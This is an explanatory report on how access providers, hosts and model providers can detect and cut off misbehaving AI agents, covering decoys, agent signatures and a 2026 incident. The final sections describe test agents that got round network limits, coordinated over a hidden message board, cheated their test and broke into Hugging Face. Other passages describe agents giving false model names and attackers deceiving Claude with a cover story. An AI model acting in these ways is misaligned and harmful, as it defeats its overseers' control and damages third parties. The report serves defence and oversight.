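Requiring a second signal can make alerts much more accurate. Suppose the provider acts only when a line also shows another sign, which appears on 80% of the lines with misbehaving agents and on 0.1% of harmless lines. If the two signals are independent, 76 of the 95 true alerts remain (95 × 0.8), along with about 100 of the false ones (99,999 × 0.001). The share of correct alerts rises from 0.1% to 43%, but the provider misses 24 agents instead of five.

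The same calculation is quicker in odds. The odds that a random line hosts a misbehaving agent are 1 to 99,999. The first signal is 95 times as common on lines that host one as on lines that don't (95% against 1%), and the second is 800 times as common (80% against 0.1%). Multiplying the starting odds by 95 and then by 800 gives odds of roughly 76 to 100 that a line showing both signals hosts a misbehaving agent.

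The two signals may not be independent, because a household that runs noisy but harmless automation may trigger both. If one in ten of the falsely flagged lines also showed the second signal, about 10,000 false alerts would remain, and fewer than 1% of alerts would be correct. Two measures of how busy a line is are therefore little better than one. A complaint from the target of an attack is much more useful, because the target can see things that the access provider can't, such as whether the logins failed.

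### Decoys built to catch AI attackers

A honeypot is a decoy server, file or password that looks valuable but that no legitimate user needs. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore expect honeypots to produce almost no false alarms. This is most convincing inside a private network. Scanners constantly probe decoys on the open internet, so contact alone doesn't show that an AI agent is involved.

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, built a decoy to detect AI agents. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes the decoy, which imitates a server that accepts remote logins. It displays text containing hidden instructions that an ordinary bot can't understand and a person would be unlikely to follow. Palisade counts a visitor that obeys as a potential AI agent, and as a confirmed one if it also responds faster than a person could. By December 2025, Palisade's *LLM Agent Honeypot*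 dashboard had recorded 16.6 million interactions, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones. The 14 came from only seven addresses, so the figure appears to count attempts rather than separate agents.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues conclude that attacks by autonomous agents were not yet significant, but add that this decoy receives only a narrow range of traffic, most of it probably opportunistic scanning. The decoy can also miss agents that ignore hidden instructions, and newer models are better at ignoring them.

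The count is also becoming outdated. ARTEX, an open-source framework in which several AI agents carry out an attack together, appeared in July 2026, and criminals and spies were using it by late August. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports this and describes a test of decoys against ARTEX. Before each attack, a language model read the code of a web application and planned fake pages and passwords to place around the real ones. The system marked a visitor as a suspect after a burst of requests for missing pages or a request that looked like a known attack technique. It confirmed the visitor as an attacker if the visitor used a fake password, opened a fake page, or attacked a part of the application that the plan had marked as risky. It then sent all the visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

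The researchers used 40 tasks based on critical vulnerabilities in real web software. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 compromised the real application in 26 tasks without decoys and in five with them. ARTEX, running on a DeepSeek model, did so in 20 tasks without decoys and none with them, although only 31 of its runs against the decoys were valid. On 20 tasks not used to design the defence, ARTEX's total fell from 15 to none. The attacks often still worked, but against the copy of the application instead of the real one. In 30 of 120 tasks with decoys, ARTEX reported a planted fake secret as genuine.

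These results are impressive, and planning the decoys cost only about $2 per application. However, the test gave each attacker its own entrance to the application, so requests from the same attacker could always be linked. Roh and colleagues note that a real deployment would have to rely on sessions or addresses to link them, and that an attacker who changed identity would be treated as new.

Decoys can also help identify the software behind an attack. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built fake services that ask for information before they release what the agent wants. One service requires the visitor to name its model and write a short justification for each request. It also leaves a request unanswered to measure how long the agent's program waits before giving up. In 32% of runs, the agent gave at least one false model name, often that of a retired model. The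 researchers combined the stated names with writing style and identified the right model among 15 candidates about 90% of the time. In a separate test with four candidates, they correctly identified the program running the model 92% of the time. When they told agents to hide their identity, the names became useless, but the writing style still gave clues.

This doesn't reveal who sent the agent, but it could tell a defender which model provider to contact, if there is one.

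Some attackers reveal much more by accident. According to Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction*, someone using OpenAI's Codex mistakenly routed a live session through one of the security company's sensors. This exposed a scanner searching the internet for a certain kind of AI server, along with its results so far.

Attackers may learn to recognise decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an attacking agent identified 97% of open-source decoys when its prompt contained specific clues, and 19% when it did not. Making decoys more realistic can help. In *Honeyval* (2026), a framework for testing web decoys, decoys run by a language model kept most attacking agents busy for longer than decoys that followed fixed rules, and agents recognised them less often. People are vulnerable too. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which all 120 professional testers interacted extensively with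 decoys, even when warned that decoys were present.

Network operators can use decoys without reading customers' traffic. Amazon already runs MadPot, a collection of tens of thousands of sensors that imitate cloud servers, and an access provider can place decoys on its own unused addresses. But a decoy only detects agents that interact with it, so it would miss an agent that reads the wrong files in a mailbox it is allowed to open.

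### The case for making detection a priority

Mittelsteadt and colleagues set out four layers of defence against attacking agents: *delay* the spread of the most dangerous AI tools, *defend* targets by making them harder to break into, *detect* hostile agents, and *disrupt* those agents by imposing costs on them or shutting them down. They want governments and companies to put more effort into detection, because nobody can disrupt an agent's servers or command channel without finding them first.

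They also rely on a mathematical point from Andrew Lohn's model of defences against large numbers of intelligent attackers. An intruder usually has to get past several obstacles and may need many attempts at each, and every attempt is a chance to catch it. An intruder that makes ten attempts, each with a 10% chance of detection, escapes notice 35% of the time. If the chance of detection rises to 20%, it escapes only 11% of the time. Even modest detectors can therefore be useful, but harmless programs also get repeated chances to set off an alarm. The argument works best where false alarms are rare, for instance around decoys inside a private network.

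The report makes five main proposals:

- digital identifiers for agents that deal with critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and banks
- AI tools to sort security alerts
- decoys designed for AI agents
- a common format for public warnings about attacks by agents
- an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange (ACE), through which companies would pool evidence and coordinate their responses

ACE addresses the problem that an attacker can divide work among several models and cloud companies, so that each company sees only a harmless-looking part. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a campaign against the Mexican government that used both Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They model ACE on the Global Signal Exchange, which companies use to share information about fraud. It has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million, and about 60% of what it shares is new to the recipient.

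The report recommends that cloud companies join ACE, contribute data and run decoys at scale, and that organisations already running decoys start recording signs of AI agents. None of its 12 recommendations names access providers or backbone carriers, although some of these companies may count as critical infrastructure. Leaving them out seems reasonable given how little they can see, but it creates a gap. The report acknowledges that attacks using open-weight models on independent hardware will remain difficult to observe no matter who joins, and in those cases a carrier may be the only company between the agent and its target.

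### How an agent can identify itself

Honest agents could identify themselves in a way that others can't fake, instead of leaving the operator to work out what they are. The leading proposal is Web Bot Auth, which Meunier (Cloudflare) and Major (Google) specify in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026).

The company that runs an agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one at a web address. When the agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to sign a short statement that includes the website's domain name, the public key's address and an expiry time. The software attaches the signature to the request.

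The website reads the address, fetches the public key and checks that it matches the signature. It can store the key to avoid fetching it for every request. A content delivery network can do this for the website. The site can then allow, limit or block all requests signed under that address, much as it now does with IP addresses.

A valid signature proves that the sender holds a private key belonging to that web address. Meunier and Major say it doesn't prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. In the simplest version, the signature doesn't cover the particular page, so anyone who observed a signed request could reuse its signature elsewhere on the same site until it expired. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours.

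Web Bot Auth is not yet a standard. The IETF approved a working group for it on 23 October 2025, according to the history of IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, but the group missed its April 2026 target for sending its main specification to the IETF's steering group. On 1 September, the draft by Meunier and Major was only at its first version as a working-group document, although some agents and websites already use earlier forms of the protocol. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a more private alternative that would let websites admit and limit wanted bots without linking each request to a particular sender.

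Access providers and backbone carriers gain little from any of this, because the signature travels inside the encrypted request.

The identifiers that Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose would carry more information. Each agent would have its own number, and its identifier would state who is responsible for it and what it may do. In their example, a hospital's agent submits insurance claims. If it suddenly asks for a patient's past records, the insurer can see that this falls outside the agent's declared task, block it and call the hospital. This is one of the few proposals that could reveal an agent exceeding its instructions, but it depends on the agent's owner declaring those instructions honestly and precisely.

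### Impostors, and the limits of a signature

Many websites let well-known crawlers through based on the name in their requests, which gives others a reason to fake that name. Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* reports more than 6 million requests that posed as AI crawlers while searching for passwords and other private files. Fastly runs a content delivery network and sells tools to block such impostors.

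DataDome's figures suggest that requests impersonating AI agents and crawlers are numerous but make up a small share of the total. *Spoofed AI agents flood websites, straining defences* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company counted 7.9 billion requests from AI agents and crawlers in January and February 2026. Another 16.4 million requests falsely used the name of Meta's main crawler, and 7.9 million falsely used the name of ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for people using ChatGPT. PerplexityBot had the highest rate of impersonation, with nearly 2.4% of the requests using its name being fake.

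Signatures would work well against this kind of fraud. If a website knows that a crawler always signs its requests, it can reject any unsigned request that uses the crawler's name.

An agent that doesn't use someone else's name can leave its requests unsigned, and a missing signature is weak evidence of dishonesty as long as many honest agents don't sign either. Suppose no dishonest agent signs. If half of the honest ones do, a missing signature only doubles the odds that an agent is dishonest. If 99% of them do, it multiplies the odds by 100. But people's browsers don't sign requests, so an agent using an ordinary browser can still be hard to distinguish from a human visitor.

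A dishonest agent can also sign its requests. Its operator needs only a web address and a pair of keys, and can abandon the address once websites start to block it. Meunier and Major say the protocol is meant for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. The charter of the IETF working group, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, excludes methods for detecting bots that don't take part and any system for rating bots' reputations.

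Signatures therefore help mainly by letting a website set aside traffic from known companies, which leaves less to examine. But a valid signature rules out only impersonation. If someone tricks a legitimate shopping agent into stealing data, its requests will still be validly signed.

A different proposal would attach the declaration to the IP address. *Why AI Traffic Needs Its IP Classification*, published by CircleID in July 2026, argues for a separate class of addresses for AI traffic. Aleksandras Sulzenko, who wrote it, is a product manager at IPXO, which leases out IP addresses. Security filters have long treated traffic from home addresses as human and traffic from data-centre addresses as a potential threat. Sulzenko thinks this no longer makes sense now that software in a data centre often acts for a person.

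Unlike a signature, an address is visible to every network on the route, so access providers and carriers could use labelled addresses directly, for example to give agent traffic its own speed limit. However, an agent on a home laptop shares its address with the rest of the household, so the label could cover only agents that run elsewhere. Meunier and Major add that cloud addresses are poor evidence of identity, because the company that owns an address may rent it to somebody else. As with signatures, people with bad intentions don't have to use the labelled addresses.

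### Shared addresses and residential proxies

An IP address often doesn't identify one person or machine, even when nobody is trying to hide. Many mobile carriers and some home internet providers put many customers, not just one household, behind a single address because the older, still widely used type of IP address has run short. If a website complains about an attack from such an address, the provider can find the customer only if the website recorded the exact time and port number and the provider kept matching records. A website that blocks the address also blocks everyone else using it.

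Agents that run in the cloud pose a similar problem. Thousands of people's agents may share one company's pool of addresses, and only that company can tell which customer's agent sent a particular request.

Residential proxies make misbehaving agents harder to identify because they relay a customer's traffic through devices in other people's homes, so it appears to come from an ordinary household. Some device owners agree to this in return for money or a free app, while others don't know about it, as with devices hijacked by the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets. A website's complaint to the access provider can therefore lead to the owner of a television box who has never used an AI agent.

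Using a residential address doesn't prove bad intent. Sulzenko writes that companies collecting public data switch to residential addresses because websites routinely block data centres. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which six of 30 ordinary web agents tried to pass as human visitors, for example by imitating the Chrome browser or using residential addresses.

Unlike the website, the access provider can see relayed traffic enter the home from the proxy service and leave for the website at almost the same moment and in similar amounts. This pattern might show that a device is acting as a relay, but not who is using it.

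### What software on the device can add

The device's operating system has the missing information about which program opened each connection, as well as which user started the program and which commands it ran. It can also reveal a model that runs locally and so produces no inference traffic.

Agent Detector, Canale and Soulis's open-source tool for Windows, checks every hour which programs are connected to any of 184 known AI services and whether those programs also run commands. It combines this with traces that agents leave behind, such as settings files and records of past activity, but doesn't read the content of messages or documents. When it finds an agent, it shows the employee a notice to acknowledge but doesn't block anything.

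Canale and Soulis tested the detector on one computer with 12 artificial agents and nine harmless workloads, and repeated the test five times. It detected every agent in most of the runs and flagged none of the behavioural twins, because it used information about which service each program was contacting. It was much weaker with agents that worked intermittently, which it detected in about one scan in three, and it missed some very short-lived ones. The researchers acknowledge that the test was too small to rank detectors.

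Agent Detector shows that an agent is present and whose account it runs under, but not whether the agent is doing harm. Many companies already use other security software that records commands and changes to files, which could show that the invoice agent had started trying other customers' passwords. The agent's owner still has to decide whether this breaks the agent's instructions.

An access provider can't install such software on its customers' devices, and many hijacked devices, such as cameras and television boxes, can't run it. But the provider can tell a customer that something on their line is scanning the internet, and when. If the computer keeps suitable records, the customer or their employer may then be able to find the program responsible.

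## What cloud and hosting companies can see and switch off

When an agent runs on a rented server, the hosting provider can usually trace a complaint to one machine and one paying account, but it mostly has to guess what the software is for.

### What a host knows about its machines

From the time a customer opens an account, a host normally keeps their name, email address, payment method and the IP addresses they sign in from. Any of these may be false or stolen, but the host can still compare them across accounts. Twenty new accounts that share one payment card are worth investigating even if none of their machines is misbehaving.

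Customers rent and manage machines through the cloud's control system, which logs each request to create, enlarge or delete one, along with the credentials used. If an agent starts renting extra servers, the host has a dated list of them. The host can also see sudden changes in an account's requests, such as when a customer with two small web servers in Frankfurt asks for 40 large ones in São Paulo. Hosts already watch for such changes because criminals use stolen cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency at the owner's expense.

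The host also measures how hard each machine works. The hypervisor, the software that divides a physical computer into virtual machines, tracks processor time, memory and disk use. The host may have less information about graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models. It often gives a whole GPU to the customer's virtual machine, and may then see how much power the chip draws but not which program is using it.

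The host can compile separate flow records for each virtual machine, including traffic between two machines in the same cloud, which no outside carrier sees. The fingerprinting experiments assumed that the observer could tell which packets belonged together. A host comes much closer to being able to do this than an access provider does with traffic from a busy household.

Hosts face false alarms too, but they can combine different kinds of evidence. A port scan from a three-hour-old account with a disputed payment card is more suspicious than a port scan alone, and a faulty backup program is unlikely to produce all three signs at once.

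### What stays out of sight

The host normally doesn't see the agent's instructions, the model's replies or the files the agent opens. ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, says in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that American cloud companies generally have no access to their customers' content. IaaS, or "infrastructure as a service", is the renting out of computing power, storage and networks. With an ordinary virtual machine, the host could technically read the memory because it controls the hypervisor, but contracts, internal rules and disclosure law restrain it from doing so.

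Confidential computing turns this restraint into a technical barrier. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that never leave the chip, so even the host's hypervisor can't read it. The customer can also get a signed statement from the chip of which software started on the machine, a step called attestation, and refuse to send any data if the software isn't what they expected. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs also support confidential computing, so it can protect an AI model while it runs.

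Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want this, but it prevents a host investigating a suspect agent from inspecting the machine's memory, even under a court order. The host still has its account records, control logs and flow records, and it can still switch the machine off. It could also use attestation itself, by running only machines that had started approved software, but this would suit a narrow service better than general server rental, where customers bring their own programs.

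### From complaint to suspension

Suppose the invoice agent runs on a virtual machine at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and starts guessing other customers' passwords. The supplier's administrator notices hundreds of failed logins from one address and looks it up in a public registry, which lists Amazon as the holder. The administrator fills in Amazon's abuse form with the address, the log entries, and the exact time and time zone. The time matters because a cloud address can pass from one customer to another within minutes.

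Amazon's staff can match the address and time to an account and compare the complaint with their own records. They normally forward the complaint to the customer and ask for an explanation. Amazon warns customers in its guidance that it may block their machines or suspend their account if they don't answer within 24 hours.

Asking the owner first works well when an agent has exceeded its instructions, but it tips off an owner who is misusing the agent. When the harm is serious, a host can act without waiting. Cutting the machine's network access leaves its memory intact for investigators, while powering it down usually erases the memory. Suspending the account stops all the owner's machines, which may include one running a shop's website or a clinic's booking system, and this is one reason to ask first.

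But an intruder can take over a system in much less than twenty-four hours. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one who went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Attackers also open cloud accounts, use them and abandon them before anyone can investigate, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services*, so a complaint may arrive after the machine no longer exists.

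The large cloud companies publish little about how many complaints they receive about password guessing or how quickly they suspend the machines responsible. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires all but the smaller hosting companies to report how many notices of illegal content they receive and their median time to act. Those figures are a poor guide to how hosts handle password guessing, because such complaints concern traffic rather than content. Response times also depend on whether the host is willing to act, and "bulletproof" hosts attract criminals by ignoring complaints.

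### Cutting off the model

If an agent depends on a model provider, the provider can also cut off its access to the model by revoking its API key. The agent's program sends this key with each request, and the provider checks it before the model does any work. Once the provider revokes the key, the program gets an error message instead of its next instruction. Commands that are already running, such as a scan, may still finish, and the program can carry on if it has another key. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* (2026) reports that a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 would require AI developers to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down.

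Some malware depends on hosted models in the same way. Decipher's *Google: Threat Actors Testing AI During Malware Execution* (2025) describes Promptflux, an experimental program discovered by Google in June 2025 that used the programming interface of Google's Gemini to rewrite its own code in disguised form. Google's researchers considered such tools immature but saw them as a significant step towards malware that adapts by itself. LameHug, which Google tracks as Promptsteal, was already in use. Akamai, which runs a content delivery network, explains that LameHug requested commands and code to execute from a model on Hugging Face, and that requests to such services usually include a key. If defenders find a copy of the malware, they can report the key inside it so that it can be disabled, which cuts off access to the model for every copy that relies on that key.

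Closing accounts has also ended much larger operations. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code that turned out to be an espionage campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers divided the job into small tasks that looked innocent and told Claude that it was helping a security firm with defensive tests.

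Anthropic could examine the whole sequence, which at its peak included thousands of requests, often several per second. Over ten days, the company investigated, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. A hosting provider with only flow records could not have seen the cover story or the summaries of stolen data that Claude wrote for the attackers, but Anthropic sees only the use of its own models.

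Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. One of them ran ten AWS servers that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys left in the code. Amazon could have mistaken this for a security company surveying app stores. Anthropic had much better evidence of the purpose because the same people used Claude in their break-ins.

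A ban can also come early enough to prevent most of the harm. Anthropic removed an account that a French advertising agency had used to write for roughly 70 fake news sites before the sites attracted much real audience. Investigators could connect the sites to one operator because they all ran on shared infrastructure behind a single deployment. Model providers need complaints too, even though they can read the conversations. Anthropic began investigating a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from an outside group, All Eyes on Wagner.

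These are cases that Anthropic found and chose to publish, so they don't indicate how many it missed. It has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards and its own investigators identified them. That is a small number for a provider with so many users, which may mean either that misuse is rare or that detection is incomplete.

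### Stolen keys and resold access

Revoking access is hardest when an attacker is using somebody else's account. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack further organisations. In the spring of 2026, a lone French-speaking activist used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets.

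Anthropic points out that a stolen key gives an attacker free computing power as well as cover. In the activist's case, malicious requests mixed with the owner's legitimate ones. The provider can revoke the stolen key without closing the owner's account, but the owner's programs then stop working until they have a new key.

Revoking one key may not delay an attacker for long. Another group stole keys for several providers' models from an AI company and switched to them automatically. It then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days.

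Some resellers buy or steal access to popular models and sell it at a discount, so the provider sees the reseller's account instead of the user. Anthropic found one that deceived its customers too, selling them cheap "Claude" access, sending their requests to a different model, and stealing their real Claude credentials to sell to other resellers. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that users are also hard to identify in hosting, which has layers of resellers and a criminal market in stolen accounts, many of them dormant.

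With a downloadable model, there may be no provider. LameHug used a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, which anyone can download. Hugging Face could refuse to run the model for the attackers, but it couldn't stop them from running a copy on another machine.

### The hardware an agent needs to run its own model

A computer that runs a model quickly has to keep all the model's parameters in fast memory. The amount is easy to estimate:

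memory in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often compress parameters to about 4 bits each, which loses some quality. The largest open-weight models have around a trillion parameters, so at 4 bits each they need about 1,000 × 4 ÷ 8 = 500 gigabytes, plus working memory for the text the agent is handling. The table applies the formula to three sizes.

| Model size | Memory for parameters at 4 bits | Typical hardware | How it would look to a host |
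|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | 16 GB | One high-end gaming card | A small GPU rental; may run at home, with no host involved |
| 120 billion parameters | 60 GB | One data-centre GPU with 80 GB | A common rental |
| 1 trillion parameters | 500 GB | A server with eight such GPUs | Expensive, but a standard product for AI companies |

At an illustrative price of $3 per GPU per hour, the eight-GPU server would cost $24 an hour, or about $17,500 a month. A criminal group that demands millions in ransom could afford that. An agent that nobody controls would need a source of money, a stolen account or somebody else's hardware.

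The size of the model a misbehaving agent needs depends on its task. LameHug's 32-billion-parameter model was enough to write simple commands, but a long intrusion against a well-defended company probably needs one of the largest models. A DeepSeek model directed the ARTEX attack framework in the decoy tests. DeepSeek publishes full-size models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, which puts them near the bottom of the table.

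An eight-GPU server would stand out at a small web-hosting company, but a large cloud has many of them, most running AI models. Its workload would not identify it either, because an agent's loop of model calls and tool use leaves the GPUs idle much of the time, as a little-used company chatbot does. An agent could also run on slower hardware. A server with enough ordinary memory, of the kind commonly used for databases, can run even a very large model at reduced speed.

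A customer's account gives a host better clues to misuse than the machines the customer rents. Large clouds usually limit how many powerful GPUs a new customer can rent, so the host can ask what the GPUs are for when the customer requests more. If a dormant account suddenly rents GPU servers, the host has reason to suspect that the account was stolen, regardless of what runs on them. A patient attacker with an established business account would show neither sign.

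An agent's model and its tools can also run on different machines. A model on one GPU server can direct many agents, each using a cheap virtual machine at another company. The company hosting the GPUs then sees steady AI traffic and no attacks, while the companies hosting the virtual machines see suspicious tool traffic from machines too small to run a capable model.

### Should hosts have to know their customers?

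Banks must verify their customers' identities, a duty known as "know your customer" (KYC). The United States has considered a similar duty for cloud companies since 19 January 2021, when President Trump signed an executive order on foreign attackers' use of American cloud services. *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* (2021), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, noted that the order could apply to many technology companies and expand the government's ability to track their users.

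The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule the Commerce Department took three years to propose, would require cloud companies and their foreign resellers to run a programme for identifying foreign customers. According to the National Law Review, they would collect each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means and source of payment, and the IP addresses used to access the account. They would also identify anyone who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25% of it.

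According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, the proposal covered content delivery networks, proxy services and domain-name resolution as well as server rental, and companies would have to report foreign customers whose transactions could help train large AI models for malicious cyber activity. A company could avoid the duty to identify customers by showing that it had good measures against abuse. Belonging to a consortium that pooled data on abuse would count in its favour, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products*.

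The rule appears to have stalled. The entry for it in AGORA, a database of AI laws, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, listed it as not finalised, based on a copy from March 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) does not include it in the highlights of Commerce's spring 2025 plans. The government normally publishes such plans twice a year, but the next two editions had not appeared by mid-2026, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting*.

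Supporters make two arguments. The Bureau of Industry and Security compared the duty to identity checks in other industries, which help companies deal with fraud, theft and the financing of terrorism. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) focuses on the most advanced AI models, and argues that checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power could warn governments of dangerous developments and close gaps in export controls. Hosts could examine these customers more carefully because there are far fewer of them than there are people renting servers, but the checks would not cover someone who runs one agent on one cheap machine.

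The most serious objection is that honest customers would bear the delay and cost of the checks while attackers got around them. ITIF expects attackers to use stolen payment details, shell companies or verified accounts bought from criminals. A host would also have to check its American customers to find out which customers are foreign. Anthropic's September 2026 report offers some support for ITIF's expectation. The group that had attacked hotel booking systems used bots to open accounts at exchanges and marketplaces, got through automated identity checks, and stored the verified accounts for later. A cloud company's checks might be better, but they would face the same methods.

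ITIF also thinks the comparison with banks fails, because a bank sees the transactions it reports, whereas a host generally doesn't see what its customer is doing. This seems right about detection, since a host can't tell from a customer's verified name that an agent has started guessing passwords. The name becomes useful after a complaint, when the host needs somebody to call or the police need somebody to question.

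Privacy is another concern. Copies of identity documents would attract thieves, and ITIF doubts that American law on electronic communications allows companies to pass customer records to the government without a legal demand. It also expects a conflict with European data protection rules. These objections apply more strongly to routine reporting than to records that the host keeps until a court asks for them. Stored records could still be stolen, and covering more small hosts would give thieves more places to steal from.

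Industry groups mostly wanted better security practices instead of identity checks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that better practices would reduce abuse more, and Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* records warnings that customers would move to foreign clouds. At the White House's request, NSTAC, a presidential advisory committee, had already examined voluntary measures in *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure* (2023). That report made Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, worry that it would be hard to tell the industry to do anything. He told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that utilities and businesses increasingly depend on cloud companies and need a guaranteed level of security from them.

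The US government has since focused on China's access to American chips. A bill introduced in June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A binding rule followed on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

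Data centres therefore have to find out who owns their larger customers, but the rule doesn't require them to verify everyone who rents a server. The threshold is 12 million units of a measure called total processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A server with eight H100s has about 1% of that and can run a trillion-parameter model for an agent.

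## Who noticed what in the AI agent incidents of 2026

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of AI agents attacking another company with no person directing them. OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators have published dated accounts, so readers can compare what each company could see with what it noticed.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit particular vulnerabilities in software. OpenAI ran it in a closed environment, without some of the safeguards in its products, to measure the limits of what its models could do. Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, since there are 198 that no model has solved in OpenAI's own runs. Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety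 organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents attacked Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the test was scored. Around 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

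### Warnings inside OpenAI before the breach

The agents got round the limits on their network access, and OpenAI's staff had seen signs of this weeks before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and noticed internet access that OpenAI didn't allow. Similar activity continued in June.

On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep (a port scan across many machines). Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. They also found that the agents were using the internal service that supplied their software packages as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

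The alert was genuine, and the investigation found the right source within OpenAI's own network, but the activity was misinterpreted. Agents in ExploitGym are asked to attack software, so a port sweep from one of its runs may have looked like part of the exercise. An outside operator would have had even less chance of telling whether it was.

The agents' heavy use of the package service knocked it offline late on 4 July, which was a further warning. After an alert the next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it down, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. But the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board, or didn't grasp its importance, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents reached the public internet at 00:06 on 8 July (all times are UTC), about three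 hours after the start of the earliest run that Wijk and colleagues examined.

OpenAI's outbound controls blocked one agent's connection on 9 July, before that agent found another way out. A blocked connection from a closed test environment should be a strong signal, because almost nothing there has a good reason to connect to the outside. OpenAI describes no alert between 5 July and 19 July, a period that covers the whole attack. It acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

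### How Hugging Face found the intrusion

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 3,779 on the 9th, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. More than a quarter came before 11 July, when the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face could hardly have recognised these early actions as an intrusion at the time, and many of them took place on other companies' machines.

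During the breach, agents obtained the first internal data at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July and ran their first command on a production machine that afternoon. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the detection to a system that uses a language model to separate real signals from noise in security records. The system flagged the intrusion by connecting several signals, none of which revealed the agents on its own. This fits the earlier calculation of how much a second, independent signal adds.

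The company didn't publish the time of the first alert. It locked the agents out on Monday 13 July and wrote that Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". One of its improvements makes serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that an alert may have gone unanswered over the weekend. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* recommends clear escalation paths and regular drills for the same reason. It also advises investigating sudden rises in errors, since legitimate work rarely produces hundreds of failed logins in ten minutes across four systems.

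Ordinary bot controls hindered the agents somewhat before anyone recognised an attack. On 10 July, according to Wijk and colleagues, Hugging Face rejected some of the agents' requests as automated because they came from an OpenAI server. One agent also noted that every proxy it had tested was blocked. These controls didn't alert anyone to a break-in, presumably because a popular website turns away bots all day.

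Hugging Face's response explains only part of the attack's decline. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and all 11 main coordinators had stopped by early that day. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some process outside the agents ended their runs, but couldn't establish which. Activity had already fallen a long way by the time Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. Some of the remaining agents then ran into invalid credentials, and one mistook the errors for signs of an overloaded service and decided to wait.

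### Connecting the two investigations

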